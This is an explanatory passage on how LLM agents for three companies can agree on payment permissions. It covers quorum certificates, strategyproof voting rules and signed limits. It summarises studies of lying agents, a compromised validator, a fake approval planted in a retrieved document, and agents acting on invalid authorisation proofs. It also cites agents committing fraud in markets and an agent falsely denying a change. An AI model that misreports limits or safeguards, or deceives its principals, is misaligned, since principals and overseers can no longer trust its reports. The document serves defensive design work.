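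The number of signatures needed to guarantee that any two quorums share an honest agent depends on the size of the group. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) uses ten agents (n = 10), of which two may lie (f = 2), and certificates of 2f + 1 = 5 signatures. Two sets of five agents out of ten need not overlap, and guaranteeing an honest overlap would take more than (n + f)/2 signatures, or at least seven. The protocol instead uses reliable broadcast, which delivers the same proposals to all honest agents, and each of them then computes the same digest.

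A certificate signed by three of four participants is also too weak for the companies' permissions. If the bank's signature is missing, nobody has checked the bank's limit. The companies need all three signatures. Any two complete certificates then share every signer, so a single honest agent rules out conflicting versions even if the other two lie. The companies therefore don't need 3f + 1 agents for safety. Any of them can stop the task by refusing to sign, but each already had a veto.

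A quorum of three out of four servers is more useful for replacing the coordinator. The servers can record the agents' votes and certify that all three agents voted yes on one digest, even if one server lies. Byzantine versions of two-phase commit usually replace the coordinator's single announcement with an agreement protocol in a similar way. The certificate still covers only the proposal's text, so it can't reveal whether a limit stated there is false.

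Other designs try to identify a lying agent afterwards. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents sign what they do as they pass a task along, and an auditor program examines the record. In tests with GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and blamed the right agent. The attackers acted alone, and colluding attackers might be harder to catch. Such a record would help the buyer in a dispute, but the bank would already have paid the €4,500.

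### Can language models agree by talking?

The protocols described so far assume that honest participants follow fixed rules. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can reach agreement with only a prompt to guide them. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains from any particular number, so agreeing on one should be easier than bargaining over a limit.

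Without any liars, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games.

| Games without liars | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt has no warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars (a ninth to a third of the group) to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each number of liars. Even one liar made the success rate collapse. The liars mainly damaged liveness, since most failed games ran out of rounds and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. For invoices, running out of rounds is less harmful than an invalid result, because the supplier waits for its money but nobody exceeds a limit.

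These groups met the 3f + 1 bound with up to three liars, so a classical algorithm would have reached agreement where the models failed. Because the liars had to send the same message to everyone, the experiment didn't test equivocation. It also covered only one lying strategy.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are small models from 2025, and newer ones do much better. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between two colours. They earned nothing unless they all chose the same colour, and each earned more if it was the one it preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games, compared with 165 of 2,160 for six older open models, although the two sets of games covered different conditions. The result still depended on which agents could see each other. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games in which the agents were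 arranged in nine tight groups of four and couldn't send messages.

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave agents different facts about the same staffing problem and let them exchange estimates and explanations for ten rounds. Across six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, the final estimates were accurate and close together in 220 of 240 runs. On a harder task that included a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, the estimates met both criteria in 92 of 240 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs on this task, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions.

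The low success rates of the Qwen3 models therefore don't apply to newer models. Agreement still depends on the model, the task and the network, and a group can't count on it in advance. Neither of the newer experiments included liars, so they don't show how well recent models cope with one.

### Leaving the agreement to ordinary code

The companies can avoid that risk, because a short program will find the lowest of three caps correctly every time. A language model can work out which permissions the task needs and fill in the proposal. Ordinary code should then send the proposals, compute the meet, compare the digests and count the signatures.

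A simple filter in code can greatly help agents agree despite liars. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In one version, code removed the highest and lowest numbers before each honest agent saw them, dropping as many from each end as there were liars. With two liars, the agents agreed in one of ten games without the filter and in all ten with it. These liars proposed extreme numbers, which are easy to filter out, but a liar that stayed within the honest range could get past the filter. The filter would also be a mistake for permissions, because it could remove the lowest cap, which may be the bank's real limit. The companies should likewise use code to process the agents' proposals, but keep the meet as their rule.

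Code should also control the signing key. The proof about overlapping quorums relies on honest participants signing only one digest per round, but language models can change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer to 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after seeing other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. A majority in one round can therefore become a minority in the next. In the paper's protocol, code waits for a stable majority, but the protocol tolerates only agents that stop responding, not agents that lie. If an agent signs €3,000 and a persuasive message then leads it to sign €5,000 in the same round, it has equivocated without intending to deceive. A program can prevent this by storing the first signature and refusing to issue another for that round.

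The same goes for checking certificates. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models invalid proofs of authorisation. A Nemotron model still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and a Llama model in 54.2%. A gate with fixed rules blocked all of these requests. In a separate test, a false claim could pass the gate if a compromised signer had given it a valid proof.

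### From free text to a signed result

Some decisions do begin as free text. If the supplier disputes a deduction, for example, several agents might read the correspondence and judge who is right. Two honest agents will hardly ever write the same sentences, so their texts have different digests even if they agree. Xu and colleagues built a protocol for this problem and tested it on claims about the climate:

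1. Software turns each agent's text into a record with fixed fields, including a verdict (support, refute or insufficient evidence), the evidence cited and the reasoning.
2. Reliable broadcast gives all honest agents the same set of records.
3. Code selects the most common verdict. If fewer than 2f + 1 agents gave it, the protocol aborts.
4. Code checks whether at least 2f + 1 of those agents also gave similar reasons. It measures similarity with an encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers. If the reasons are similar enough, the digest covers the verdict and a rounded average of those numbers.
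5. If the reasons differ too much, the digest covers only the verdict and the vote count. The protocol aborts here if the leading verdict is tied with another.
6. The agents sign the digest. If fewer than 2f + 1 valid signatures arrive, the protocol aborts.

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 50 claims with ten GPT-4o-mini agents, two of which were liars, and simulated the signatures. The protocol reached a certified result on 90% of the claims when the liars wrote without seeing the honest agents' texts, and on 92% when the liars read those texts first. The result also covered the reasons on 74% of the claims in the first case and 72% in the second.

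One of the certified results was wrong. Five honest agents had judged the evidence insufficient, and three had judged that it supported the claim. Both liars voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five, and the protocol's published rule was to break ties in favor of "support". The protocol checked for ties only when the reasons differed. The five agents who voted "support" had given similar reasons, so the honest minority's verdict received a valid certificate. Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that require a lead whether or not the reasons differ.

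| Required lead | Certified, liars write blind | Certified, liars read first |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 90% | 92% |
| 1 vote | 88% | 92% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 64% |

A lead of one vote removed the wrong result but guarantees nothing in general. With f liars, a lead of more than f votes guarantees that the leading verdict also leads among the honest agents, because the liars can add at most f votes to it. With two liars, the lead must be at least three votes. Xu and colleagues also proved that with guarantees this strong, checking the reasons can't certify any claim that a plain certified vote would miss. In the test, both methods certified the same claims.

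Checking the reasons also did little to keep out bad ones. In a smaller test, liars gave the same verdict as the honest majority and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning. The digest covered between 70% and 100% of these corrupted reasons, depending on the type of attack. Honest agents' reasons already differed so much that a stricter threshold would have excluded many of them too. A simple comparison of the words used detected such attacks better than the encoder. It also gives exactly the same result on every machine, whereas the encoder's numbers can vary very slightly between runs, and any difference that remains after rounding changes the digest.

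The format of the answers mattered more than the method of comparison. When the agents gave answers of at most six words instead of free text, the typical distance between honest answers fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while the attackers' distance hardly changed. Honest answers became nearly identical, so a plain text comparison would have been enough. The test covered only eight claims, but permissions suit short answers well because their fields are fixed from the start. The billing agent can explain at any length why the supplier wants a cap of €8,000, but only the figure goes into the digest.

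## When agents misreport their proposals

A certificate with all three signatures shows that the companies' agents hold the same configuration, but the proposals behind it may still be false. The vote in two-phase commit doesn't catch a misstated limit either, because the agent that misstated the bank's limit is the same one that should check the result against it.

Markets where agents buy and sell services have the same problem. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, describes tasks that look correct at every step but still end badly. For example, a registry can confirm who an agent is without showing that the agent can do the work it advertises.

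### Limits, needs and safeguards

A misreport can make a principal's limit look too loose or too strict, or it can concern something other than the limit.

| Misreport | Example | Effect on the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated limit | The payment agent proposes €8,000; the bank allows €3,000 | may be too loose |
| Understated limit | The payment agent proposes €1,000; the bank allows €3,000 | may be too strict |
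| False claim about needs | The purchasing agent says it needs the contracts to check invoices, but it doesn't | may persuade others to allow more |
| False claim about safeguards | The purchasing agent says a person reviews every payment, but nobody does | may persuade others to allow more |

An agent might understate a limit to block a task its principal dislikes, or to bargain. For example, the bank's agent could open at €1,000, then offer €3,000 in return for a fee. Overstating a limit makes less sense for the principal, but an agent trained to complete as many tasks as possible could have a reason to overstate it.

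The other side can also talk an honest agent into a false report. Suppose the billing agent writes that the invoices are urgent and that every other bank accepts €8,000, and the payment agent raises its figure even though the bank's limit hasn't changed. Sun and colleagues therefore list persuasion robustness as a separate requirement, under which messages with the same facts should lead to the same report, however the sender words them. They distinguish it from capability soundness, which ties an agent's advertised performance to the agent actually running, and from incentive compatibility, which makes truthful reporting an agent's best choice. A payment rule that removes every reason to lie can still fail if an agent believes whatever it reads.

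### What one liar can do to the meet

As before, Lᵢ is the set of actions that principal i allows, Pᵢ is its agent's proposal, and the meet is C = P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. C lies inside every proposal, whether or not the proposal is true. If agent i is honest, its proposal also lies inside its principal's limit:

C ⊆ Pᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ

This argument assumes nothing about the other agents. If all agents are honest, the configuration is within every principal's limits. If one agent overstates what its principal allows, the configuration can exceed only that principal's limits, because every action in it also appears in the other agents' honest proposals.

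In the invoice case, the payment agent's false report of €8,000 produces a cap of min(5,000, 8,000, 8,000) = €5,000 instead of the true €3,000. The bank may have to make payments between €3,000 and €5,000 that it never allowed. A payment of €6,000 is still blocked because the purchasing agent truthfully reported the buyer's €5,000 limit. If the buyer's limit were €2,000, the lie would have no effect. The group stops enforcing a limit only if no honest agent reports one that is at least as strict.

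If more agents lie, the result loosens further, but never beyond an honest agent's proposal. If the purchasing agent also lies and proposes €20,000, the cap rises to €8,000, the supplier's true limit. Only if all three agents overstate is there no honest proposal to limit the result. This could happen without a conspiracy because, as Sun and colleagues point out, agents often share models, prompts or sources, and so make the same mistakes. If the three companies' agents run on one model and it misreads an ambiguous clause in their framework agreement, all three proposals can be wrong in the same direction.

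The same reasoning applies to duties such as human approval. If the bank requires a person to approve each payment over €1,000 and its agent leaves this out of its proposal, the duty is dropped unless another company's agent asks for it.

So under the meet, an agent that overstates its limit mainly harms its own principal. It can also harm the others, because they plan around the agreed cap. If the bank's gate still enforces the true €3,000 limit, it will block a €4,000 payment that the purchasing agent has already promised.

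The design itself has one exception. If access to the buyer's contracts depends on the buyer alone, no other proposal can narrow an overly generous one from the purchasing agent.

Understating a proposal can only make the meet smaller, so the configuration stays within every limit. It mostly hurts the others, such as a supplier still waiting for its money. It is also hard to object to, because a bank may lower its limit whenever it likes, and the other companies can't tell whether the bank is being cautious or its agent is holding out for a fee.

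### Claims that change another agent's limit

The argument above assumes that each principal's limit is fixed, but real limits often depend on what the other side does. Suppose the bank allows payments up to €5,000 if a person at the buyer reviews each one, and up to €3,000 otherwise. The purchasing agent falsely claims that there is a reviewer. The payment agent applies the bank's policy faithfully and proposes €5,000. The meet is then min(5,000, 8,000, 5,000) = €5,000, which is €2,000 more than the bank allows for a buyer without a reviewer.

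Here one agent's lie has caused a breach of another principal's limit, which it could not have done by misstating its own principal's limit. The chain C ⊆ Pᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ fails at the second step because the payment agent, though honest about the bank's policy, based its proposal on the safeguards the buyer claimed, while Lᵢ depends on the safeguards that exist. False claims about safeguards therefore seem more dangerous than false limits, even though they don't enter the calculation directly.

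The payment agent can avoid the risk by proposing only what the bank would allow whether or not the claim is true. That limit is €3,000, so a person has to handle larger invoices. The bank needs evidence for the claim before it can safely allow more.

Agents can also misreport which actions they need. Somebody has to supply the list of needed actions, N, before a protocol can check that the configuration C covers it. If the purchasing agent pads the list with access to contracts, a helpful agent on the other side may grant that access so the task can continue. If the purchasing agent leaves payments off the list, a configuration that allows no payments can pass the test N ⊆ C, and the supplier finds out only after it has shipped.

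### Liars under a threshold rule

Suppose up to f agents lie under a threshold rule that requires k supporters out of n. At most f of an action's supporters are then liars, so

honest supporters ≥ k − f

When k = n, the rule is the meet, so an action passes only if every honest agent supports it, and there are at least n − f of them. For any smaller k, an action can pass even if an honest agent refuses it. If k ≤ f, f liars can add any permission without an honest vote.

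Lower thresholds do protect against obstruction. An action that all n − f honest agents support will pass even if every liar refuses it, provided that k ≤ n − f. A group that wants at least one honest supporter for each action, and also wants to stop liars from blocking, must therefore choose

f < k ≤ n − f

Such a k exists only if n ≥ 2f + 1. With three agents and one liar, it has to be two.

That choice has a drawback. Suppose the purchasing and billing agents truthfully report payment limits of €5,000 and €8,000, and the payment agent can report any figure.

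| Supporters required | Cap if the payment agent reports €3,000 | Lowest cap it can force | Highest cap it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | €8,000 | €8,000 | no limit |
| Two | €5,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| Three (the meet) | €3,000 | €0 | €5,000 |

With a threshold of two, the payment agent can't lower the cap below €5,000, so it can't hold up the task. But a false report of €8,000 raises the cap to €8,000, which exceeds both the buyer's limit and the bank's. Under the meet, the same false report leads to a cap that exceeds only the bank's limit.

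### When lying about a payment limit pays

The harm that misreporting can do matters less if agents have no reason to misreport. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. An agent that wants to do well can then report truthfully without guessing what the others will do.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a result about any rule that picks one outcome without using chance, can produce at least three different outcomes, and lets participants rank the outcomes in any order. Under such a rule, either one participant always gets its favourite outcome or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Three yes-or-no permissions already make eight possible configurations, so any fair rule for combining proposals will sometimes reward misreporting unless the agents' preferences have some structure.

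A cap on payments often has such structure. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied single-peaked preferences, where a participant has one favourite value and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are. Suppose the bank's favourite cap is €3,000, because lower caps bring in less fee income and higher ones carry more risk of fraud. It then prefers €2,000 to €1,000, and €4,000 to €5,000. It may prefer either €2,000 or €4,000 to the other, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak.

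With such preferences, taking the lowest reported cap is strategyproof. Assume for now that each company's favourite cap equals its limit. The three peaks are then €5,000, €8,000 and €3,000, and the result is €3,000. The bank gets its favourite cap, so it has no reason to misreport. The purchasing agent would like a higher cap, but raising its report has no effect, and lowering it either changes nothing or moves the result further from €5,000. The billing agent is in the same position.

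More generally, as the table above shows, once the others have reported, an agent can only choose from a range of caps, and the rule moves any report outside that range to the nearer end. For example, the payment agent's range under the meet is €0 to €5,000. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that the best value in a range for someone with a single-peaked preference is the median of the two ends and the peak. A truthful report gets that value, so no other report can do better.

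Moulin also determined which other rules work. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) states the theorem, a rule treats all participants alike, never picks a value when another would suit everyone better, and is strategyproof if and only if it has the form

cap = median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the reported peaks. The designers choose the constants a₁ to aₙ₋₁ in advance (two for three agents), and these constants act like the votes of imaginary participants.

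| Constants | Resulting cap for €3,000, €5,000 and €8,000 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| €0 and €0 | €3,000 | takes the lowest cap |
| €0 and no limit | €5,000 | takes the middle cap |
| No limit and no limit | €8,000 | takes the highest cap |
| €4,000 and €4,000 | €4,000 | keeps €4,000 unless all three peaks are above it or all are below |

All four rules are strategyproof, including the thresholds of one and two supporters. They differ in which agents' limits the result can exceed, and only the lowest cap always stays within every agent's limit. No other rule in Moulin's family guarantees this. The efficiency condition keeps the result between the lowest and highest peaks, so a rule that never exceeds the lowest peak must always choose it.

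Averaging, by contrast, rewards lying. The average of the three true peaks is about €5,333. If the purchasing agent reports €4,000 instead of its true peak of €5,000, the average becomes (4,000 + 8,000 + 3,000) / 3 = €5,000, the amount it prefers.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that with single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule also resists groups that coordinate their reports. Weymark extended Moulin's results to any set of at least two values on a line, so they still hold if the companies offer only a few fixed tiers, such as €1,000, €3,000 and €5,000. But the resistance to groups assumes that nobody pays anyone else for a report. If the supplier secretly pays the bank's agent for every large invoice that goes through, the agent's own peak moves up, and reporting it honestly no longer conveys the bank's preference.

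The assumption that a principal's favourite cap equals its limit can fail. A limit is the most that a principal allows, while its favourite, or peak, is the cap it would like best. If the bank allows €3,000 but prefers €2,000, its agent does best by reporting €2,000. That report is truthful under Moulin's theorem, where agents report peaks, but it is an understatement in a protocol that asks for limits. No rule of this kind can get the agent to reveal the €3,000 limit, but the configuration stays within every limit, so the companies lose only some payments that the bank would have allowed.

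The result also covers only one round of reports. If a failed round leads to a second one, the payment agent can open at €1,000, wait to see whether the buyer offers a fee, and raise its figure later. A cap on the number of rounds limits how long the agent can keep doing this.

Some preferences have a single worst value instead of a peak, and outcomes improve in both directions away from it. Suppose the buyer most wants a cap of €5,000, because its agent can then settle the whole batch. With a cap of €0, its staff would pay everything by hand, as they do now. A cap near €3,000 is worst, because the buyer would have to run both processes. If the bank reports €3,000, a truthful purchasing agent gets the buyer's least favourite result, and it can do better by reporting €0. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* reports that when every participant may have preferences of this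 shape, a strategyproof rule can choose between at most two outcomes, the lowest value and the highest.

### Several permissions at once

Most of a configuration consists of yes-or-no permissions, so agreeing on these means choosing a subset from a list. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied this kind of group choice in *Voting by Committees*. They assumed that preferences are separable, meaning that each participant either wants or doesn't want each object regardless of which others the group chooses. For example, if the buyer has separable preferences and wants email access, it wants that access whether or not the agents may read contracts.

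Barberà and colleagues proved that on this domain, the rules they call voting by committees are exactly those that nobody can manipulate and that allow every subset as an outcome. For each object, such a rule specifies which groups' support is enough to include it, and adding members to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) explains that if the rule must also treat everyone alike, it reduces to a quota for each object. The meet sets every quota to n.

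No agent gains by lying under such a rule. For each permission, the others' reports either determine the outcome, so the agent's answer makes no difference, or leave the decision to the agent, which should then say yes if it wants the permission and no if it doesn't. When preferences are separable, this choice doesn't affect how the agent should answer on other permissions.

Quotas can differ from one permission to the next without creating a reason to lie. The companies could require all three agents to support payments but only two to support a shared log. They could also let the buyer alone decide about its contracts, because a committee rule can approve a permission exactly when the buyer supports it. This exception still allows honest reporting, but it removes the other companies' protection against an overstated permission. The companies can also add payment caps to the list without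 creating a reason to lie, if each company's preferences about the cap are single-peaked and don't depend on the yes-or-no permissions.

### Linked permissions

Permissions for a real task often depend on each other. Suppose the purchasing agent wants permission to email the supplier that payment is coming (a) and permission to have the payment made (b). The pair is worth 10 to the buyer, and doing nothing is worth 0. Each alone is worth −1, because an email without a payment is a broken promise, and a payment without an email leaves the supplier unable to match the money to an invoice.

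The bank, for its own reasons, offers only {a}.

| Purchasing agent proposes | Meet with {a} | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, the truth | {a} | −1 |
| nothing | nothing | 0 |

The buyer ends up 1 worse off by proposing truthfully than by proposing nothing. The theorem of Barberà and colleagues doesn't apply, because the buyer wants the email permission only if it also gets the payment permission. The buyer can do best by hiding what it wants even when each company acts sensibly.

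Whether the agent should lie depends on what it expects the bank to offer. If the bank offers both permissions with probability p and only {a} otherwise, the truth is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that knows nothing about the bank should therefore usually tell the truth, but it should lie if it has watched the bank refuse payments all week. Past dealings or a leaked draft of the bank's proposal can thus lead an otherwise honest agent to lie.

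Links can also give an agent a reason to ask for too much. Suppose the buyer needs one channel for queries and can't monitor two. Email alone is worth 5 to the buyer, the supplier's web portal alone 4, both together −1 and neither 0. If the purchasing agent expects the others to allow just one channel and thinks each equally likely, proposing the buyer's favourite, email alone, is worth 2.5 on average, while proposing both is worth 4.5. But if the agent proposes both and the others allow both, the buyer gets both channels, which is worth −1.

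Checking that the configuration covers the whole task removes the first problem. If N = {a, b} and the protocol aborts whenever N is not inside C, the meet {a} leads to an abort, which is worth 0. An honest proposal then yields either 10 or 0, so proposing nothing can never be better. The check can therefore help with honesty as well as with unfinished tasks, provided that the needs are reported honestly. The companies could also treat the two permissions as a single item that each agent accepts or refuses. This is simple, but a task that needs only the email permission would get neither if the bank refused payments.

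### Rewards for taking part

Some designs pay agents to join a task, and the literature uses "incentive compatible" for two different properties of these payments. Sun and colleagues use it to mean that truthful reporting is optimal, while Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, use it to mean that no member of a coalition would rather leave.

Their design lets nodes in a network, each of which hosts agents for one organisation, form a coalition for a single task before they call any tools. The coalition must have all the capabilities that the task requires, and the reward for the finished task must cover everyone's costs. Each member's share has to satisfy

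share of the reward − cost of its work − cost of communication ≥ 0

The right-hand side is zero because Yang and Zhu assume that a node earns nothing outside the coalition. They note that this makes their condition the same as individual rationality, which requires only that joining be worthwhile.

They tested the search for a coalition in a simulated network of 40 nodes. Each node had a random selection from five health-care capabilities, such as reading scans or checking insurance rules. Starting from one node, the algorithm searched outward and found three nodes within two links that together had all five capabilities. The total cost was 4.51 and the reward was 8.25. In repeated simulations, coalitions became smaller as individual nodes gained more capabilities. The simulations included no language models, so the results don't show how agents behave.

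The algorithm assumes that each node's reported capabilities and costs are true. With a surplus of 8.25 − 4.51 = 3.74, a member could exaggerate its cost by up to that amount and the coalition would still be affordable, though a cheaper coalition might replace it. A node could also claim that it can check insurance rules when it can't. The coalition would then appear to have every capability it needs, but the task would fail when it reached that node. In the invoice task, a reward like this could make it worthwhile for the bank to take part, but it wouldn't ensure that the bank's reported limit is true.

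### How language-model agents report

The theorems assume that participants follow their interests exactly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models report truthfully when truth is the best strategy. Three agents bid for one item worth, for example, 40, 65 and 90 to them. Each sent a sealed bid, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The agent that values the item at 90 wins at a price of 65 with any bid above 65, so it can't gain by bidding less than 90. If the agent that values it at 65 bids 95 to win, it has to pay 90.

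Albayaydh and Zhao ran the auction 30 times with each of two models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Item went to the agent that valued it most | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Winning bid equalled the true value | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Range of winning bids | 75 to 100 | 90 every time |

They conclude that a rule's guarantee of strategyproofness doesn't automatically carry over to the agents that use it. The data support a narrower conclusion. The rule was strategyproof with both models, since neither could gain by misreporting. Llama-3.1-8B's winning bids were on average only 0.93 below the true value, and some were above it, which no clever bidder would choose, so its misreporting looks more like imprecision than strategy. Both models are also small and old by now, and the auction repeated essentially the same situation. An early run also made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful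 than it was, because the software took the first number in its answer as the bid instead of the last.

Small errors that are harmless in this auction can matter for permissions. If the bidders with lower values report truthfully, a bidder who bids 95 instead of 90 still wins and pays 65. But a payment agent that reports €3,100 when the bank allows €3,000 may loosen the cap by €100, and the chain C ⊆ Pᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ no longer holds for the bank.

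Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents bargain over 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the reverse preference. Their joint value was 400 if each took all of the good it preferred, and 300, or 75% of the best result, if they split both goods evenly. The agents negotiated in free conversation, in a fixed message format, or in that format with a program that checked each message before delivery. Their instructions were to keep their valuations private unless the protocol required them.

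| Share of the best joint value, when the agents agreed | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than an even split. Llama 4 Scout did better with the fixed format, and the checker mainly made both models' results less variable. The agents could have found better trades by saying what they cared about, and companies that hide their priorities from one another would probably miss similar trades over permissions. In a third experiment, three agents had to divide five tasks. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 runs, but flaws in the setup make that figure hard to interpret.

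Like the protocols for agreeing on a configuration, the checker can't detect a false value in a message that follows the rules. It can reject a message that arrives out of turn or offers more than exists. In the auction format, each agent also has to commit to a hash of its bid before anyone reveals theirs, so it can't change the bid afterwards. But an agent that commits to a false value and later reveals the same value passes every check. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program can't detect manipulation that stays within the format.

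Newer models also misreport when the situation rewards it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put GPT-5.1 agents in markets where an expert seller knows what the customer needs but the customer can't tell, as often happens with car repairs. The agents were dishonest both by default and when prompted to maximise their own earnings. When the same agents met repeatedly, the experts got away with widespread fraud because the customers paid attention mostly to prices. Letting customers remember how individual experts had treated them helped only slightly. Outside such experiments, ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described an agent that falsely denied making a change.

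These markets resemble the claims about needs and safeguards more closely than the auction does. The auction's rule made lying pointless, but in the repair market the expert profits from the lie and the customer may never find out. The bank is in the customer's position when the purchasing agent says that a person reviews every payment, because the bank can't tell from an invoice whether anyone has read it.

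## Checking what an agent reports

The bank can't watch the buyer's staff, but it doesn't have to rely on the purchasing agent's word alone. It can ask for a document the buyer signed, evidence about the software behind the agent, or a second source, and it can penalize lying.

| Check | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit signed by the principal | the principal approved this figure | whether the figure is current, and anything the principal itself gets wrong |
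| Attestation of code and hardware | which program is running, and on what kind of machine | whether the program is any good and its inputs are true |
| Permissions derived from the task | the agent didn't choose its own permissions | whether the task description is honest and the software read it correctly |
| Independent re-check | a second source agrees | whether the second source is right |
| Penalty after an audit | nothing in advance | lies that no audit finds, and agents that don't respond to penalties |

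### Limits signed by the principal

The simplest way to stop the payment agent from misstating the bank's limit is to have a system at the bank sign a document stating it, such as "payments up to €3,000, valid today", which the agent only forwards. If the agent raises or lowers the figure, the signature no longer matches. The signed ceilings in InterSAGE work similarly, but they apply to everything an agent does rather than to one task.

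The signature shows that somebody with the bank's key approved €3,000. The figure may have changed since then, as with the capability list from March. A signature also doesn't show whether the principal's own statement is true. The buyer can sign a declaration that a person reviews every payment when nobody does. The bank has then raised its limit because of a safeguard that doesn't exist, though the signed declaration gives it better evidence in a later dispute.

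### A signed token and an independent check

Signed limits also fail if the agent can get at the signing key. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection is left in that case. The system tested passes each task from a supervisor to a researcher, then to a validator that reviews the request, and then to an executor that changes a database of email records. The researcher and the validator ran on a Gemma 4 model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe.

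In the main attack, a compromised program took the validator's place. It approved every request and held the key for signing approvals. The executor had two defences:

- *Signed token.* Each approval must carry a valid signature for this task, and works only once.
- *Policy check.* The executor looks up the action and the data it affects in a separate set of rules, whatever the validator has approved.

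| Defence | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Safin and colleagues compared all four conditions once, with 60 trials in each. They repeated the first and last conditions with three random seeds and got the same rates every time.

The token's failure follows from the set-up, since anyone who holds the key can sign. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test this. The policy check's success was also partly built in, because the first set of rules copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the trials. The researchers then wrote a second set by hand that listed permitted actions without using the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe task. But the same group wrote the tasks and both sets of rules, so the experiment shows which defence provides the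 protection, but not how well such rules would cover unfamiliar tasks.

A second attack planted a fake approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the fake approval also made it block 49.1% of the safe ones, even with both defences on. When an extra model call removed the fake approval first, the validator blocked only 7.4% of the safe tasks. It approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, but the executor's checks stopped those.

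The bank's gate should therefore look up the bank's limit itself instead of accepting every configuration with a valid signature. This works because the bank has its own record of the limit, but it can't check the buyer's staffing this way because it has no such record of it.

### How many signers a lie needs

If there is no independent record, the companies can ask for more signatures. Zhu and colleagues use the term *authority cut* for the smallest group of signers that could authorise a false claim. For example, if an agent claims that a manager has approved a $100 expense, the authority cut is one signer when one signature is enough, and two when the rule requires two of three signers.

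The three companies could require both the purchasing agent and an outside auditor to sign the claim that a person reviews payments. A false claim would then be accepted only if both signers were dishonest or compromised. This holds only if the signers control their keys separately, because one break-in is enough if both keys are on the same server. The auditor must also refuse to sign claims it can't support, or the purchasing agent could get a false claim accepted on its own.

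Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks. When fewer signers were compromised than the authority cut, the model carried out none of the protected actions that rested on false claims. When the number of compromised signers reached the cut, it carried out all of them. Llama was the only model to pass the qualifying pilot, which tested behaviour as well as answer format, so although the test confirms the mechanism, it doesn't show how often agents in general act on false claims.

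In the test with invalid proofs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Nemotron and Llama. Across 48 tasks, GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of trials and Claude in none. The gate was certain to succeed in that test because it checks every proof with fixed rules.

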